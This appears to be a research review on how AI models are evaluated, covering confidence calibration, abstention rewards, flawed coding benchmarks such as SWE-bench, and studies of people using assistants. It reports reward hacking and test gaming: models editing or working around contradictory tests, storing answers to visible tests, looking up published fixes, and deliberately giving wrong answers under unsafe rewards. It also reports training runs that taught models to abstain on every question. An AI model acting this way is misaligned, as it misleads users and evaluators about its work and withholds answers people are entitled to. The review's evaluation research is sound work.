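| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After RLVR, the model had probably learned to claim near-certainty every time. A model that claims to be 100% sure of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. The RLVR model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and had an ECE of 0.37, and on the other tasks it was wrong on 46% and had an ECE of 0.46. Its stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLVR improved calibration on HotpotQA but worsened it on the other tasks, and the improvement probably came only from the model being right more often.

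The confidence reward adds a Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives its confidence as 60%, it scores 0.36 on average. If it gives 100%, it scores only 0.20, because it loses a full point in the 40% of cases where it is wrong.

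A model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence. If that answer has probability *p* of being right, it scores *p*² on average, which rises with *p*. An obviously wrong answer given with 0% confidence would also be perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.

This depends on the balance between the two terms. With the Brier term alone, the honest 60% answer would earn −0.24, and a deliberately wrong one would earn 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the combined reward is safe only if the weight on the Brier term is no more than 1. At a weight of 2, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.12, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. In the paper's experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards deliberately gave wrong answers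 to some questions in ordinary datasets.

Even with the safe version, stated confidence was off by an average of 21 percentage points on the six other tasks. A low ECE isn't enough by itself, because a model that is right 62% of the time could report 62% confidence after every answer and have an ECE of 0. An evaluator should also check whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which AUROC can measure just as it does for leakage detectors. The model trained with the confidence reward had an AUROC of 0.69 (chance is 0.5) on HotpotQA.

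Asking a model to think about its uncertainty is a poor substitute for this training. When Damani and colleagues had the RLVR model analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Rewarding abstention, and how it fails

Mohamadi and colleagues built the penalty into training. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence threshold of λ/(1 + λ). The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH. The last three columns give each model's scores under different penalties.

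| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered correct answers by only one point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors further, but the model then declined to answer a third of the test questions. Each of these three models scores best under the penalty it trained with, but on MATH this was true for only three of the five penalties the researchers tried.

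Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with varying penalties stated in the prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the separate models. A benchmark that states the threshold in each question would therefore still be hard for a model trained specifically for it.

Too large a penalty can teach a model to abstain on every question. In an experiment with logic puzzles, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on all of them. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 steps but on only 10% by step 300, so a developer who stopped early would have concluded that the method had failed.

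In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on multiple-choice medical questions. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". They found that small changes in that reward can have large effects.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Abstained, Granite 2B | Abstained, Qwen3 4B |
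|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The thresholds in the second column follow from the rewards. If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2p − 1 is greater than the reward for "I don't know". These thresholds help explain the jump. Granite was right on about 47% of the questions before training. A model with that accuracy that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should answer everything when the threshold is below 47% and nothing when it is above. Granite could distinguish them to some extent, since at a reward of 0 it was right on about 70% of the questions it still answered. Qwen started at 67.5% and changed more gradually.

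Even in the better results, correct answers fell along with wrong ones. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and its correct answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Training failed in a different way on open-ended math. Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no examples of it to reward, and the trained model never abstained. To provide such examples, Jha and colleagues first trained the model to imitate answers in which they had replaced a random 30% with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, they didn't teach the model which problems to abstain on. After reinforcement learning, that model abstained on 39% of the problems but solved only 35%, compared with 66% for the model trained without the imitation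 stage.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models trained heavily for reasoning don't necessarily abstain less. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B refused 54% of the unanswerable competition problems, compared with 37% for an older DeepSeek model of the same size. On UMWP, the rates were 82% and 50%. The models also differ in ways other than age, but the comparison shows that a model can be good at math and still refuse many unanswerable problems.

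A lower hallucination rate is harder to interpret. If a developer gave a new model more reinforcement learning and its rate fell by half, that would be evidence against the idea that such training always makes models guess more. But the rate could have fallen because the model learned more facts or because it started declining more questions, including ones it used to get right. If the developer had also changed other parts of the training, we couldn't tell from the rate what reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards would have done by itself.

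A model's hallucination rate also depends on how evaluators define it. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 20% if measured over all questions, 29% over the questions it answered, or 40% over the questions it didn't get right. Evaluators use all three definitions, so a reader can't compare two published rates without knowing which definition each uses.

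In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by counting each outcome separately. They gave five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions in two forms. One form was complete, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" The other left out who or what the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?"

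| Question | Correct | Wrong | Asked for details or declined | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.9% | 38.5% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| Missing its subject | 31.8% | 34.5% | 33.7% | 52.0% |

On the incomplete questions, the models asked for details or declined about a third of the time, and otherwise usually answered as though nothing were missing. The share of wrong answers fell slightly, but this isn't clearly an improvement, because the models answered far fewer questions and got more than half of those wrong.

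The wording of the answers gave users little warning of errors. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges were still somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. Sadi and colleagues tested finished models, so these results don't show how much of the problem came from exam tuning. They also set reasoning to the lowest available level or turned it off, and longer reasoning might have changed the results.

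### Reporting correct, wrong and abstained answers separately

The before-and-after comparison used for answer style also works for abstention, but the test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions on subjects users ask about. The easiest way to get matched pairs is to remove a necessary detail from an answerable question, as Sadi and colleagues did, and have a person confirm that the new version has no definite answer. At least some of the answerable questions should be factual, because if they are all math problems, the test can't detect a model that refuses everything else.

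The developer should run the test once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that allows abstention and states a penalty. In several of the training experiments above, prompts allowed the model to say "I don't know". Users rarely give this permission, so a model may abstain less often in ordinary use than in those experiments.

Each reply to an answerable question is then labeled correct, wrong or abstained. A request for a missing detail counts as abstention. A person should check a sample of the labels, because mistakes are easy to make. Sadi and colleagues found that their raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and had to relabel 247 of 1,420 replies. A program that looks only for the exact words "I don't know" will also mark these requests as wrong.

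Here is an example with made-up numbers, using 500 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions.

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 300 (60%) | 340 (68%) |
| Answerable: wrong | 100 (20%) | 150 (30%) |
| Answerable: abstained | 100 (20%) | 10 (2%) |
| Error rate among answers | 25% | 31% |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 120 (60%) | 30 (15%) |

An accuracy score would show an 8-point improvement. The full table shows that the tuned model answered 90 more of the answerable questions, for a net increase of 40 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. It also answered most of the unanswerable questions, which it had declined before tuning.

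Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On the answerable questions, tuning added 40 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so the tuned model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 0.8 times the credit for a correct one. With a one-point penalty, the score falls from 40 to 38 after tuning, and with a three-point penalty it falls from 0 to −22. The developer should report scores at several penalties and leave the choice between accuracy and abstention to the release decision.

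The 100 abstentions before tuning could have been sensible or overcautious. The developer can check by asking the untuned model those questions again and requiring a best guess. If 25 of the 100 guesses are right, abstaining was the better choice under most penalties for wrong answers. If 80 are right, the model was declining questions it could answer, and some of the gain after tuning came from correcting that.

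If the assistant's answers will include a confidence score for users, the developer should also record that score for every answer and report ECE, AUROC and average confidence together with accuracy. An ECE close to the error rate suggests that the model gives near-certain scores every time, as the RLVR model did in Damani and colleagues' experiment. If the answers won't include a score, the developer can count how many wrong answers and how many correct answers contain a hedge.

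A test with more questions can detect smaller changes. A 20% error rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 16.5% to 23.5% with 500 questions, but about 12% to 28% with 100, which is too wide to detect most changes a developer would care about.

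## Comparing passed tests with usable code

A coding task graded by tests is an exam, even when it comes from a real project, because a program marks the code right or wrong. Tests catch many real faults, but each one detects only what its author thought to check, and most check what the code does rather than how it is written.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project where the task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. Under the grading criteria, this is a reason to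 reject the model's code.

Tests also tend to miss poor readability, edits to unrelated files, and new code that duplicates a function the project already has. Users also leave some requirements unstated. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) mentions a prompt in which a user reports a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a closely related part. A thorough programmer would fix both. Exam prompts leave less to infer. For example, Cognition quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 prompt that lists what the hidden tests check and how much faster the new code must run.

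### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from bug reports and feature requests that developers had resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix. Without seeing the tests, it has to write a change that passes both the tests the old code failed and the tests the old code passed. The second group shows whether the change broke anything else.

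Some tests in SWE-bench rejected correct fixes, and some issue reports were too vague to act on. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and in August 2024 released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Model launch announcements then routinely included scores on it.

By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 in all:

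- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that the description didn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't request. One task describes a single problem with a math function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

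If all 82 tasks were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% could improve only slightly without knowing what the hidden tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning identified roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced specific details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini did this from a task's ID alone.

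On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older test "Flawed". Frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. Some of the faulty tests rejected correct work and others accepted incomplete work, so the faults can lower or raise scores.

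### Training on SWE-bench solutions and testing on Django

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) is the closest test of whether tuning for a coding benchmark helps with other coding. It takes seven models that other groups had trained on records of AI agents resolving SWE-bench-style issues, and compares each with the model it started from. The new tests used Django, a Python web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so any general improvement in coding should have been easiest to find there.

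Shibaev and colleagues wrote three kinds of task around the same 359 methods (functions that belong to a class):

- Generation: write a method from its description, given the rest of the file.
- Completion: write the second half of a method, given the code before it and no added description.
- Repair: find and fix the one broken method in a file, given the error report.

The researchers graded the answers with Django's own tests. For each method, they used only the tests that failed when they replaced the method with an empty stand-in, and they excluded methods that no test covered. Each model had one attempt and no tools. Each model also attempted 341 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

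| Model | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Generation | Completion | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (starting model) | 7.0 | 28.2 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | 37.2 | 25.8 | 66.6 | 48.8 | 13.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | 38.0 | 27.3 | 68.8 | 57.7 | 41.8 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2 | 25.2 | 66.6 | 55.2 | 40.1 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 34.4 | 29.6 | 67.4 | 58.2 | 40.7 |
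| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (starting model) | 1.8 | 15.2 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | 19.0 | 17.3 | 54.9 | 41.2 | 15.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 15.2 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 23.0 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 42.2 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 44.3 | 51.3 |

The training raised SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. On the other four tests, 18 of the 28 scores fell and 10 rose. No model improved on all four, and four of the seven got worse on most of them (the paper's text gives the number as five, but its table shows four). Repair scores fell for six models, even though repair looks the most like fixing a reported bug. Generation scores rose for six models, but by less than 5 points each.

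Most of the total loss on the Django tasks comes from SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, which sometimes ignored the required output format. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in tags that the grader couldn't read. The other five models gained an average of 26 points on SWE-bench, while their average on the Django tasks fell from 53.0 to 51.4. For most of these models, the training didn't help or hurt much outside its own kind of task. Shibaev and colleagues traced the answers that went from right to wrong across all seven models and found that 47% had format or parsing errors and 53% had real mistakes in the code.

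The order of the models changed a great deal. In the published scores for all ten, the rank correlation with SWE-bench is about 0.77 for generation, 0.31 for repair and 0.07 for completion. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B came ninth on SWE-bench but first on completion and second on repair. SWE-bench score would have been a poor basis for choosing a model to complete code in an editor.

The training does seem to have taught the models to work inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model search files, edit them and run commands over many steps. When Shibaev and colleagues ran the generation task in a harness with a ten-step limit, the starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 8.6% and the trained SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 39.6%. Without the harness, they scored 64.1% and 66.6%. So the starting model could already write most of the methods but couldn't operate the harness well, which probably also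 explains part of the 33-point gain on SWE-bench. That skill is useful to anyone who runs the model as an agent. Multiple-choice practice similarly let older models show what they already knew.

Shibaev and colleagues also trained the two Qwen2.5-Coder models on 3,180 other Django methods, making a separate version of each model for each of three tasks. All six versions improved on the task they had practiced, by 5 to 23 points, but 13 of their 18 scores on other tests fell. The 32-billion-parameter version trained on completion gained 14.5 points on completion and lost 22.8 on repair. None of this training used an agent harness, so a switch between agent work and single answers can't explain these losses. Training on repair, however, raised generation scores for both models, by 5.0 and 2.8 points.

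These experiments trained open models with at most 32 billion parameters on narrow data, whereas large laboratories train on a mix of many kinds of tasks. Each model also had only one run, so small differences mean little.

A larger, newer model provides some evidence of transfer. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that training raised the score on FrontierCode 1.1 from 44.2% to 50.0%, with similar gains on three other agent benchmarks. On FrontierCode 2.0, released seven weeks later, Cognition reports 17.7% for K3 and 23.9% for SWE-2, so the gain carried over to harder tasks. But SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models compared on both versions, possibly because its training suited the earlier one better. All of these benchmarks test agents, so the results can't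 show whether SWE-2 also improved at tasks like completion.

### Combining features that pass separately

Developers usually let an agent run a project's tests while it works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far those test results can overstate the quality of the program. It gave agents 30 programs to write, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see a written specification and tests of individual features, but not a held-out set of tests that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test did both in the same query. The specification said the program had to handle such combinations, so the held-out tests added no requirements.

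The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Almost all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code still had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points with each of the three strategies Zhao and colleagues used to choose which draft to improve. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for each tenfold increase in code size, and it reached 100 points on some programs of more than 25,000 lines. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but giving an agent more steps didn't reliably close them.

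Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursues the measured goal at the expense of the intended one. The term fits a run in which the agent stored answers to the visible tests instead of writing a working compiler, but it fits less well when an agent writes features that each work alone but don't share data properly, because an honest programmer's first draft could fail the same way. In either case, a user who sees only the visible tests pass will think the program is better than it is.

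### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes closer to showing a model putting the tests ahead of the request. The researchers altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. For instance, the task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers instructed the model to follow the task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a conflict. A model that followed these instructions would score 0%.

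GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had changed one expected test result, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. To pass, a model had to work around the conflict between the changed test and the task description, for example by editing the tests or by treating the tested cases differently from other cases. The SWE-bench tasks involve many files and more tools, which may give a model more opportunities to do this.

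Stricter instructions sharply lowered pass rates on LiveCodeBench problems whose tests contradicted each other. GPT-5 passed as many as 92% with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest, while OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated the workarounds, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests preserved those scores but blocked only some of the workarounds.

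Rewarding a model for passing tests could teach it to behave this way, but *ImpossibleBench* can't show that this happened because it covers only finished models. The behavior also doesn't always increase with ability, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did it less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

### Asking maintainers whether they would merge the code

A maintainer reviews proposed changes to a project and decides which to merge. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change.

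They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had once merged, and accepted only 68%. Maintainers are evidently inconsistent, or stricter than they used to be, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. Added up over the five models, the results form a funnel:

| Stage | Changes | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted (95 tasks × 5 models) | 475 | 100% |
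| Passed the tests | 265 | 56% |
| Maintainers would merge | about 100 | 21% |
| Same, adjusted for the 68% human rate | about 150 | 32% |

The last two rows are based on METR's average gaps between the pass rate and the merge rate, which were 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the changes that passed the tests.

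Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, although they had passed the tests. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

The maintainers were lenient about missing tests, but the models were at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't treat the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

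FrontierCode is designed to judge code as a project's maintainer would. Maintainers wrote its tasks for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change. Lu and colleagues check for these faults with ordinary tests, limits on which files a change may touch, and a language model that reviews the code's quality. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there can't detect the problem the agent was supposed to fix.

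A change with any blocking fault scores 0, and other changes earn points according to how many criteria they meet. The best score Cognition reported on version 2.0 in October 2026 was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score isn't a merge rate, because an acceptable change can earn less than full marks. Fable 5.2 must therefore have avoided every blocking fault in at least 49.1% of its attempts, and probably in more. The score also depends on the model that judges quality, which may have its own biases.

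### Separating weak tests, leaked solutions and learned habits

Weak tests would let some unusable code pass even if nobody had tuned a model for the benchmark. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and regraded 11,041 previously passing code changes from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 19.8% of them. In one Django task, the code had to convert a password to text, but the original tests only used passwords that were already text, so 25 changes passed without doing the conversion. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and all 30 agents changed rank. Some of the new tests may be too strict, as many of the originals were, although Yu and colleagues included a step to prevent this.

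Leaked solutions raise the score in a different way, by letting the model submit code that may be correct but that it didn't work out itself. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how much agents gain by looking up published fixes during a test. He compared SWE-bench Pro scores before and after cutting off agents' access to the web and to each project's later history. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Composer 2.5, which is made by Jain's own company, Cursor, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The tasks stayed the same, so added difficulty can't explain the drop as it might on MaxxBench. Losing access to ordinary documentation may explain some of it.

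An automated audit by Jain found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs. Those runs accounted for about 55 points of its score, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model couldn't look up fixes, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks unaided.

Learned habits are the hardest of the three to measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying hidden test rules after researchers changed its instructions, and the Django study found both real coding mistakes and misplaced agent-style formatting. But none of these studies had maintainers review a model's code from before and after it trained on tests, so nobody can say how much of the gap METR found comes from tuning.

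A developer with checkpoints from before and after tuning can test whether tuning changed how often passing code is usable. Both checkpoints should attempt the same unpublished tasks, with no way to look up a fix, and be graded with tests that someone has already tried hard to pass with incorrect code. Maintainers can then review the passing changes without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. The fairest comparison uses only the tasks that both checkpoints pass, because the tuned one may also pass harder tasks, where good code is more difficult to write.

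Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the earlier checkpoint passes the tests on 160 of 400 tasks, and maintainers would merge 96 of the passing changes. The tuned checkpoint passes the same 160 tasks and 80 more. Maintainers would merge 64 of its changes on the shared tasks and 40 on the additional 80. The merge rate on the shared tasks drops from 60% to 40%, which suggests that the tuned model writes worse code. It still produces more mergeable changes in total, 104 against 96, but reviewers have to catch 136 changes that pass the tests and shouldn't be merged, up from 64.

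## Measuring whether people are better served

A maintainer who reviews a model's code judges what the model produced by itself. Most people use an assistant in conversation, where they decide what to tell it and how much of the reply to believe. To find out whether they are better off, an evaluator needs three scores on the same tasks: *M* for the model alone, given the full task, *P* for people without the model, and *T* for people using it. Two differences then matter:

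interaction gap = M − T and uplift = T − P.

The gap shows how much of the model's measured ability is lost when people use it. The uplift shows how much users gain from having the model, and it can be large even when the gap is large. The uplift depends on what people without the model are allowed to use instead, since an assistant may help more than relying on memory but no more than a web search.

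People who choose to use AI may be more skilled than people who don't, or may have easier tasks. The evaluator should therefore decide at random who gets the model, or which tasks each person can use it for.

### Medical advice that didn't reach the final answer

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to act out medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and a response got credit if it named at least one.

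The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
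| Participant's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group did better at naming conditions, with a success rate of roughly 45% and odds of success 1.76 times those of the participants with models. The groups didn't differ significantly on the course of action. Having a model therefore didn't improve people's results on either measure, although the models did well at naming conditions by themselves.

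The table shows that relevant conditions came up 18 to 32 percentage points less often in conversation than when the model had the whole scenario. Participants included them in their final answers even less often, a further drop of at least 31 points.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

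The second loss came partly from how participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the relevant ones. Their shorter lists also had fewer chances to include a relevant condition.

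Scores on exam questions were a poor guide to these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while under 20% of its users got that scenario right. Simulated patients, played by another language model, were also a poor guide. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

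The participants were acting, so people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or less clearly because of stress. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better too. Laban's team found that newer models still lose accuracy when details arrive over several messages.

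### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) collected all three scores for 396 MMLU questions. In the main study, 650 people answered some questions alone and others while chatting with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. They couldn't copy and paste the questions, because the researchers wanted them to write as people do when a question is in their heads. For the model-alone scores in the table, the model received the full question with its answer options and could reply at any length.

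| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Person alone | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary math | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school math | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College math | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

The two "person alone" columns differ because different people took part. The table covers participants who went straight to the model, but results were similar for those who first tried each question alone.

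In math and physics, people using GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points below the model alone, but 14 to 29 points above people working without it. People using Llama did about as well as the model alone in math. On moral scenarios, they scored 23 points higher than the model but no higher than people working alone. They did better than the model because they often rejected its wrong answers.

The choice of model also mattered less when people used the models than when the models worked alone. GPT-4o's average lead over Llama fell from 25 points to 9, and to 5 among people who had tried the question first. A company choosing between the two might reasonably prefer Llama, the smaller model, if it is much cheaper to run.

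An exam score can also understate how well people do with a model. When GPT-4o had to reply with only a letter, as many MMLU evaluations require, it got 74% of the elementary math questions right, 18 points below the score of people using it. Across all subjects and both models, letter-only scores differed from the scores of people using the model by an average of 21 points, compared with 10 points when the model could reply freely.

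Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern of an exam, in which the user closely restates the question, the model answers and the user submits that answer. They then examined over 300 conversations in which the participant answered incorrectly, even though GPT-4o alone had answered the same question correctly in all 50 attempts. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69%, the user began with something other than a close restatement, and a common problem was a missing detail. So in most of these failures the model had not given the user a right answer, whereas the medical participants often failed to use a good suggestion.

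The two studies also found different results on whether the models helped, probably partly because their comparison groups differed. Bean and colleagues let people without a model search the web, while Chang and colleagues told theirs not to use outside tools. The tasks also differed. An MMLU question contains everything needed to answer it and offers four options, while a patient has to work out which symptoms to mention.

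### Timing developers with and without AI

Uplift can also be measured as time saved. In a February update, METR (2026) describes two trials in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (interval 2% to 39%). METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude the tools weren't capable. At the time, METR had also found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. Both can be true because a model that can finish a self-contained task may still slow down an expert who has to explain a familiar project to it and check its work.

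The first trial's result is now out of date, and the second trial, which began in August 2025, shows how hard it has become to update. The second trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

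METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. If AI halves the time on five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of those five, the trial will measure only 14%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven more people away. Time was also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

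Even a perfect measurement of time would not show whether code written with AI was as good as code written without it, and some developers told METR that the quality differed. Maintainers would have to review the finished changes to compare quality.

### Testing models on a research group's own work

Epoch AI instead tests whether a model can do the work of Epoch AI's staff without help. This measures *M* on realistic tasks, so it can show whether benchmark scores predict useful work. Because the test leaves out *P* and *T*, it can't show how much an employee would gain from using the model.

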